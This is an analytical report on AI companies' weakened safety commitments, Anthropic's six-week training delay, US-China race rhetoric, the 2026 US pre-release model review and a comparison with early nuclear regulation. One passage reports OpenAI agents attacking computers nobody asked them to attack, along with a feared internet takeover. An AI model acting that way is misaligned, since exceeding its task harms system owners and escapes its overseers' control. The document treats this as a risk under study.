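Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to accept most of it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third because, under the second, the company would be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They also thought the old policy discouraged honesty, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

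The defense of Anthropic is strongest on transparency and weakest on credibility. A pause would have shown other companies and governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously, but a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release probably wouldn't. Williams and Freund report that some people had lost trust in Anthropic's commitments, but that the company didn't lower any safeguard already in use.

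Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, said both companies cared more about beating each other and global competitors than about safety. Anthropic replied that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that the company cited its scaling policy as evidence. Anthropic had weakened that policy seven months earlier.

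The broadest attack came on November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety organized the statement, which had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The center also organized a 2023 statement on AI risk that Amodei and three of Anthropic's other founders signed.

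"Quietly" is unfair to the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained in public. It fits the 2024 footnote better.

The statement is some evidence that weakened promises reduce trust, but only among people who follow AI closely. Signatories chose to take part, and the lost pledge was one of several complaints, along with lobbying and the AI race. They also disagree about what AI companies should do. Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that one signatory was Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement for faster AI development. Verdon is unlikely to have signed because Anthropic had become less willing to pause.

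### The six-week delay

Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since the summer. Second, a group of OpenAI agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, and Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet.

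Amodei proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, coordinating among companies in democracies, and coordinating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors and has begun working with such evaluators.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model act as people intend). No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei (2026) also set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include mandatory testing and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers could use a much more capable model to help build future ones. Anthropic will wait 14 days as an experiment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced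 AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

The delay looks like a costly signal if six weeks is a large part of the company's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial". Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 45% of the 93-day gap that Raschka measured for the best Chinese model.

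But research continues while one training run is delayed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that such a delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 3% of the same gap, though the true figure may be slightly higher.

The waiting periods would have a greater effect if Anthropic kept to them for as long as AI was rapidly improving itself. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how long this would delay superintelligence.

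| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's and the last is Gould and Bostock's. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from versions of one model, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. If the figures are right, neither wait would provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic should wait longer without asking its competitors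 to do the same.

Investors didn't seem to see the delay as costly. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. At the company's initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, that would be a gain of about $105 billion. A company that cared only about money would delay training for such a gain, so the announcement reveals little about Anthropic's sincerity. However, rumors that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may also have affected the price.

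If investors reward a careful company even in a close race, caution costs the company less than its leaders fear. One morning's trading is weak evidence for that, but the surge in downloads after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests the same.

Moving staff is probably a better signal than the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company loses research every week as a result, although it could move the staff back. It also loses sales by pausing general release.

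Outsiders still need a way to check. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one set of models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

The delay shows that a company can slow down with rivals close behind. But Anthropic chose to delay, and nothing in Appendix A required it to, so nobody can count on it to do the same next time.

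### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two of Anthropic's main competitors had adopted similar exceptions a year before its rewrite. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

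Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific. The company argued that some protections help society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, and said its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

OpenAI's version is easier to check, because a competitor's release is public and OpenAI promised to announce any change. Neither company distinguishes between foreign and domestic competitors, so a Chinese model could well trigger OpenAI's exception. Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download, and users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. If China stays three to four months behind, OpenAI might have a reason to relax its safeguards within months of its own model becoming dangerous.

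Rivalry can also reduce safety without any change to a written policy. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, down from several months. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. The newspaper linked the change to pressure from competitors such as Google, Meta and xAI, all American. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. Shorter testing isn't always worse, but some dangerous abilities appear only after testers spend weeks giving a model extra training.

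### How well companies keep their promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept the promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward. On average, companies earned just over half the available points. OpenAI came first with 83%. Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, and 11 of them scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but keeps the details secret would also score zero, so the score partly measures how much companies disclose.

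The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling and colleagues, scored 12 of these on 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Because the scores measured the quality of each framework, a company could have kept its promise to publish one and still scored badly. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear threshold for pausing development, without which a promise to pause is not enforceable.

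The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies' overall safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies received a D or D−: xAI, Meta, and the Chinese companies Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, which may influence its choice of criteria, but a panel of independent experts assigns the grades.

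Such grades also depend on what counts as safe. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the French developer Mistral objected that a report critical of the industry penalized companies that release models openly. Mistral argued that its customers can add the controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in secret what is safe is also risky. This defense is reasonable for ordinary business uses, but a customer who wants to misuse the model won't add controls.

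These studies show that companies only partly kept many of their promises, which could happen in any industry where nobody enforces them. None of the studies compares the same companies with and without a foreign rival.

### Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments that an industry alliance had organized. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behavior, protect data and be more open about risks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found considerable overlap with the Seoul commitments in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025). But the Chinese companies didn't promise to stop developing a model if they couldn't control its risks.

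There is little public evidence of compliance. Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments, but none of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored came from a Chinese company. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) recorded in July that DeepSeek and its leaders didn't discuss extreme risks.

That same month, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published China's most detailed framework. Much like Western thresholds, it sets "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. The laboratory then tested models from several countries and concluded that none had crossed a red line. However, a research institute's framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

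A company that publishes little evidence of its safety work may still be doing that work. Chinese developers must register chatbots with regulators before offering them to the public, so they may give officials information that an American company would publish on its website. Those checks mostly concern illegal or politically sensitive content, though, and reveal little about the risks of biological weapons or loss of control. A company trying to catch up may also have more reason to skip safety work, which would fit Armstrong and colleagues' model. But xAI and Meta, which operate under American law, received grades similar to those of the Chinese companies, so a low score need not be due to a company's nationality or China's position in the race.

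### When competition improves safety

Amodei's answer to these criticisms is what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others to follow. The term doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. Amodei gives hiring as an example. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, the company asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

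There is some evidence that one company's safety commitments can lead others to make similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks like Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies, including these two, that had followed Anthropic's example by early 2026. Some competitors also added filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish similar plans. Anthropic says it could introduce its ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, so competition didn't prevent this improvement.

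Anthropic is judging its own influence here, and governments deserve some of the credit for the other companies' frameworks. Most of those companies published theirs only after the Seoul summit, where signatories promised to do so. The companies might have written similar plans without Anthropic's example.

Companies can also weaken their promises by copying one another. Anthropic broadened its exception for competitors in October 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published similar exceptions in the following six months, and Anthropic then rebuilt its whole policy around the idea. The three companies may have reached the same conclusion separately, but Williams and Freund worry that other companies will now use Anthropic's rewrite to justify weakening their own commitments.

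Most of the safeguards that survived already existed and were affordable. Anthropic gave up promises about future measures that might weaken its competitive position. Competition seems to encourage safety improvements that help a company recruit staff and win customers, and to discourage those that would make it fall behind.

### Competitors at home and abroad

Commercial competition is enough to explain the weaker promise. If every Chinese developer stopped work, American companies would still be only a few months apart, and Anthropic's argument about careless competitors would still apply.

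Chinese competition alone might also have been enough to undo the original promise. Even without American competitors, Anthropic's first commitment to delay would apply only if it had clear evidence that no Chinese developer would soon match its model. With Chinese public models three to four months behind, it might not have that evidence. Ending only American or only Chinese competition therefore might not restore the original promise.

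National and commercial rivalry are also hard to separate when a government is the customer. Axios reported in July that AI companies that once broadly prohibited military work now seek it. National rivalry creates the demand for military AI, and companies compete for the contracts.

An American law that bound every domestic developer would remove the fear of losing to another American company. Developers might then be able to slow down for several months, based on Amodei's estimate of the lead over China. Amodei wants such a law, along with export controls to protect the lead and talks with China on safety.

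Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an agreement between the two countries. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations fail. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to prepare a way to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

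Greater openness in China could help even before an agreement. Anthropic's second commitment to delay depends on strong evidence that all its close competitors are careful. As long as a leading Chinese developer publishes little about extreme risks, Anthropic can say it lacks this evidence, however careful the American companies become.

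## How the race with China is used in American and Chinese policy

The US government, which would have to pass the law Amodei wants, describes AI as a race. The first line of President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, describes a race for "global dominance". American officials and companies have cited that race as a reason to remove safety rules. Since June 2026, the administration has also cited foreign threats as a reason to restrict who may use the most powerful American models.

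### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for staying ahead in a 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AGI within a few years and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Transformer quotes his warning that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He proposed a trillion-dollar program of data centers and power plants. He also saw a lead as protection against accidents, because only a country well ahead could slow down at a dangerous moment without letting a dictatorship overtake it.

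The same year, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a group of democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to advanced chips. Authoritarian countries would then have to choose between accepting democracy in return for a share of AI's benefits and facing a much stronger military alliance.

Both men assume that someone will use the time a lead provides to work on safety. So far, American developers have used little of it that way, and Anthropic's six-week delay is the clearest example of a company doing so. Threatening a rival with a superior army also increases enmity, which offsets some of the safety benefit of a lead in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

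Amodei earlier stressed the opposite danger. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* quotes his 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China "can create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". The two views are consistent if he now thinks the race is unavoidable and losing it would be worse than taking part.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defines winning the race differently, as making sure that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". A lead in customers gives American companies no spare time to work on safety, and a rule that slows them down simply loses them sales. Sacks complained that President Biden's executive order on AI had "hamstrung" American companies without anyone asking whether China would do the same.

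The two versions lead to opposite policies on chips. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China, whereas Sacks has argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than China learning to build its own. A politician who says the United States must win the AI race could therefore support either policy.

The Action Plan mostly follows Sacks. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building data centers faster and spreading American technology abroad. But it also tells officials to test frontier models for national security risks, an idea that became much more important a year later.

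### Who gains from talk of a race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race was under way, because it makes cooperation and careful public debate harder and could start the race it describes. In a later essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh criticized the narrower idea that the United States and China are racing toward a permanent, decisive advantage over each other.

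Companies have cited the race to seek public money and to argue against restrictions on their technology. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money so that OpenAI could compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make the United States fall behind Chinese competitors.

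The clearest example involving frontier models is the campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025, the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded group, ran advertisements about the race, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

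OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and cite it in support of every proposal, including faster construction of data centers, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Some of these policies may well help the United States compete. But OpenAI would benefit from all of them even if China had no AI industry, so its support is poor evidence that the country needs them.

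Self-interest doesn't make the argument false. Chinese public models are close behind American ones, and Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author is writing with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view.

The effect of the lobbying is also hard to judge. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses. A year later, he signed SB 53, which relies more on disclosure than SB 1047 would have, so the opponents of strict rules got part of what they wanted. But many of them had objections unrelated to China, and the race argument didn't stop California from regulating frontier models.

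### What Chinese plans and spending suggest

China's plans show little sign that its government is racing to build AGI. Its AI Plus initiative, the most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry and public services, mainly to help the economy and cope with an aging population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

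Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution drew the same conclusion in testimony to a congressional committee that April, saying that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve many industries and services, and that achieving AGI is not their goal (Chan, 2026). Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, do say they hope to achieve AGI. But China's government has not pooled the country's computing power for a national project, which a serious state-led attempt would probably require.

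Spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. When Chan testified, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

However, these figures may reflect Chinese companies' constraints more than their goals. American export controls limit the chips they can buy, and investors give them much less money. A company that wanted AGI but couldn't get enough chips would also concentrate on efficient models and practical products.

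China is racing in semiconductors, and American policy helped start that race. Chan describes a program "like" the Manhattan Project to make China largely self-sufficient in chips, and says two rounds of American controls accelerated it. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41%. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. This is good evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern that a race can become self-fulfilling, although the controls also slowed Chinese AI in the short term, as their supporters intended.

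Public plans can't rule out secret ones, and Chan notes that China's military has long wanted to use AI. The critics therefore have a stronger case that Washington has exaggerated Beijing's interest in AGI than that there is no race. Their point also offers limited reassurance about safety, because a Chinese company can release a dangerous model even if the government has no plan for AGI, and an American company that fears being overtaken will still respond to that model.

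Describing AI as a race can also make it harder for people in China to argue for stricter rules. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House published the Action Plan, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety guardrails to make their case. In the United States, Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at an event on international regulation, and the head of the American Edge Project said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

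### How fear of foreign rivals led to oversight

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The Trump administration, which had promised light regulation, then began planning a review of new models. Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version in private on June 2, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

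The final text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", based on classified tests of its cyber abilities.
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
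3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorize any licensing requirement. Its stated aims include protecting American technology from "adversaries" and strengthening "our global AI dominance", but it doesn't name China. The tests cover only hacking, so they would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or might escape its developer's control, unless those risks involved hacking.

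Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a license before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. The law firm calls extending export controls to AI models unprecedented. According to a Reuters report summarized in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), the letter said that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models.

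Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't check the nationality of every user. Two weeks later, the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5. A department spokesman told Fortune (2026) that officials had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". The government then lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to DW, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

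This episode counts against the simple form of the claim. Fear of foreign rivals made the government more cautious and kept two frontier models off the market for 19 days, at considerable cost to an American company. It probably also led Anthropic to improve its security, which would help protect people from criminals as well as spies. But the controls depended on who was using the model, so they weren't aimed at an American who wanted to attack a hospital's computers, even though shutting the models down stopped that person for a time too.

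On June 26, OpenAI also limited a release, offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. It said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Altman called the restriction "bad news", and the administration cleared a broad release on July 8. By mid-July, officials were also deciding which companies could use new models early, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official nevertheless told CNBC the government doesn't approve releases.

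Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in the legal publication Lawfare that these steps together amount to a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Some conservatives agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, says the supposedly voluntary order was creating involuntary licensing.

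Their description seems fair for the summer of 2026. No law made OpenAI ask for permission, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models. The letter to Anthropic made an unstated threat credible. But how officials treated two companies over a few weeks doesn't show how they will treat the next developer, or whether they would dare to shut down the models of a company with better political connections.

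Conner finds it ironic that Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's order, which contained only two main kinds of regulation for AI and cloud companies, both small compared with the system Trump's own administration has built.

The race with China soon became an argument against these controls too. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned that limits on American models could slow innovation and let Chinese rivals win abroad. The framework that officials completed in August leaves out open models, so it doesn't cover most of the best Chinese models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the former Biden adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian said this could help Chinese companies. Officials considered other ways to restrict Chinese models, including a trade blacklist, but had not chosen one by August.

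This exclusion also limits how much the review can protect people. If the cyber abilities of Chinese open models also lag by only about three months, anyone could download a model with roughly the abilities that worried the NSA soon after the review. Defenders can use those months to fix weaknesses, but the review can only delay the danger unless it also covers open models or the United States reaches an agreement with China.

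### A secret testing framework

The Trump administration doesn't plan to publish its AI evaluation framework. According to the AI Now Institute, only participating companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can see the details. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the details on September 1, arguing that the public shouldn't have to trust the administration blindly (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government released 132 pages that month, but the AI critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

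The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on October 30 officials refused to release the most important documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. They withheld all 30 records they had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of these records. The table combines that description with the text of the order and the leaked details of the framework reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

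| Question | What the public can learn | Account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What do officials test? | Cyber abilities, using classified tests | Federal Register |
| Which models are covered? | Closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, with no clear definition of either | Axios |
| Who decides? | The NSA director, after consulting other officials | Federal Register |
| Who gets early access? | The government withheld 28 records that identify trusted partners | Bot Mutiny |
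| What is the legal authority? | The government cites a draft order from May, which it also withheld | Bot Mutiny |

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the tests were published, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers could learn which abilities officials fear most. The government says disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also says the lists of trusted partners come from companies' confidential customer lists.

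These reasons for secrecy are much less convincing when applied to the legal authority or the general definition of a covered model. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the tests classified and still publish a threshold based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. A published threshold would also help smaller companies, which the White House didn't invite to its August meetings.

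The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check, and says this weakens the framework's credibility. The NSA may be testing models very well, but if the director cleared a dangerous model under political pressure, few people outside the government could find out.

Secrecy also makes favoritism hard to rule out. Conner imagines the administration secretly giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or delaying one company's model to help a competitor that the president's family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts when it restricted the company's models, so people have reason to ask whether security was the only motive. Conner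 accepts that another administration might legitimately have taken similar action. He wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to challenge restrictions in court.

The review may therefore make frontier models safer without giving the public good reason to trust it. In O'Neill's terms, people can't place their trust intelligently without the evidence to tell a careful review from a political one. An independent inspector or members of Congress with security clearance could check the classified parts on the public's behalf, but people would have to trust them instead.

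### Trump's changing statements

Trump's public remarks that autumn did little to clarify the policy. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

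These statements are easier to reconcile if Trump objects to public rules but not to government control. Putting an intelligence chief in charge of the task force and keeping the framework secret both fit that reading. The early November remark also resembles a competitor-contingent commitment, because it makes American guardrails depend on China's position. But Trump didn't say how far behind would be too far, so neither companies nor voters can predict when he would drop the guardrails.

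### China's binding rules

China does regulate its AI companies to some extent, though Sacks complained that nobody had asked whether it would. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023, two months before Biden signed his order. They bind companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public in China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and all providers must keep illegal content out of their output.

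China's measures show that a country can regulate AI while trying to catch up with a rival. But they protect the Communist Party as well as the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes the result as a government veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products can output. The institute fears that American pre-release review could develop the same way, because a government that can block a company's revenue can demand almost anything in return for approval.

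Concern for the industry also softened the rules. Unlike the earlier draft, the final version exempts research and products that companies don't offer to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a very dangerous model without breaking these measures, as long as it doesn't release the model to the Chinese public. Rivalry may have contributed to the exemption, but the desire for economic growth would have been reason enough to add it.

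### From safety to security

Describing AI development as a race with China seems to weaken some rules and change the purpose of others. It gives politicians and companies an argument against public safety rules that slow developers down, as in Trump's repeal of Biden's order and the campaign against SB 1047. The evidence that this argument decided either outcome is weaker, since those who used it had other reasons to oppose regulation.

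The change of purpose is easier to document. According to the Cairo Review, researchers first proposed restricting advanced chips to prevent anyone from misusing AI, but by 2022 the policy was mainly a way to slow China down. The June 2026 controls similarly treated access by foreigners as the problem. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, says the question of access is moving "from open politics into the narrower register of national security".

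Security rules can prevent serious harm, and they may be the only strict federal controls this administration is willing to impose. But they tend to cover theft and hacking better than accidents or loss of control, and officials can keep them secret. Most Americans say they want binding safety standards and independent testing. A classified review by an intelligence agency might give them some of that protection, but not the independent testing.

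## Nuclear weapons and nuclear power: rivalry, public trust and arms control

The United States has given a secretive security agency control of a dangerous technology before. Between 1954 and 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built the country's nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, while the government was in an arms race with the Soviet Union. During the same years, the two countries signed their first arms control treaties. The nuclear case can therefore help test whether rivalry damages public trust and whether rivals can limit a technology together.

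### One agency with three jobs

In 1946, Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. Rivalry with the Soviet Union later helped persuade Congress to let private companies in. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, an official history, Walker and Wellock (2010) explain that forecasts in the early 1950s showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity, and that officials worried more that the Soviet Union would build useful reactors first. In 1953, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray described a "nuclear power race" and warned that if the Soviet Union won, countries short of energy would drift toward it. David Sacks now makes a similar argument about getting the world to use American AI.

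In 1954, a new law made a commercial nuclear industry a national goal. It required the Atomic Energy Commission, which also made nuclear weapons, to encourage the industry and protect the public from its hazards.

### Castle Bravo and what the AEC told the public

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. The yield was 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, though planners had expected 6 megatons. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) reports that fallout, radioactive debris that drops from the cloud, reached 236 islanders, 28 American personnel and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat. The government tried to control what people learned about the test, but the boat returned to port two weeks later with a sick crew.

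AEC chairman Lewis Strauss tried to calm the public on March 31. The table compares his *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954) with the National Security Archive's account.

| Subject | What Strauss said | What the records show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The boat's position | It "must have been well within the danger area" | It was 14 miles outside |
| Why fallout hit the islands | The wind shifted | The nature of the explosion dropped the debris nearby, according to a later government study |
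| The islanders' evacuation | It happened "promptly" | People on two atolls waited two days |
| The islanders' health | They seemed "well and happy", and doctors expected no illness | People from Rongelap Atoll suffered severe effects |
| The fishermen's skin lesions | Chemicals in the coral were the likely cause, not radioactivity | Later research put the crew's dose at 290 roentgens, when the limit for AEC staff was 3.9 |

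Some of these statements may have been honest mistakes, since doctors couldn't know the long-term effects after a month. But officials also hid bad news. In May, a congressional committee received an AEC report warning that some of the fishermen might not recover, and officials asked the committee not to disclose it. In July, the State Department learned that an American cannery had found three radioactive tuna and decided not to tell even its own embassy in Tokyo. One of the fishermen died that September of liver disease, which the radiation may have made worse.

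Strauss kept reassuring people about tests in Nevada. In April 1955, he said their fallout had "barely added" to natural radiation, according to the newspaper report *Dangers from Tests*. That could be true for the average American and still mislead people living downwind. Near the test site, 1,420 pregnant ewes and 2,970 newborn lambs had died after tests in 1953, according to the Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA*. In 1980, 27 years after those tests, a House subcommittee concluded that fallout was "more likely than not" the cause and that the AEC had knowingly disregarded evidence of the link, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* reported.

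Independent scientists found some of the evidence much sooner. In 1958, the Committee for Nuclear Information, a citizens' group in St. Louis, began collecting baby teeth. Its *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet* explained that the body treats strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout, much like calcium. Rain carried strontium-90 to the soil, plants absorbed it, cows ate the plants, and children drank the milk. The teeth therefore recorded how much fallout had entered children's bodies.

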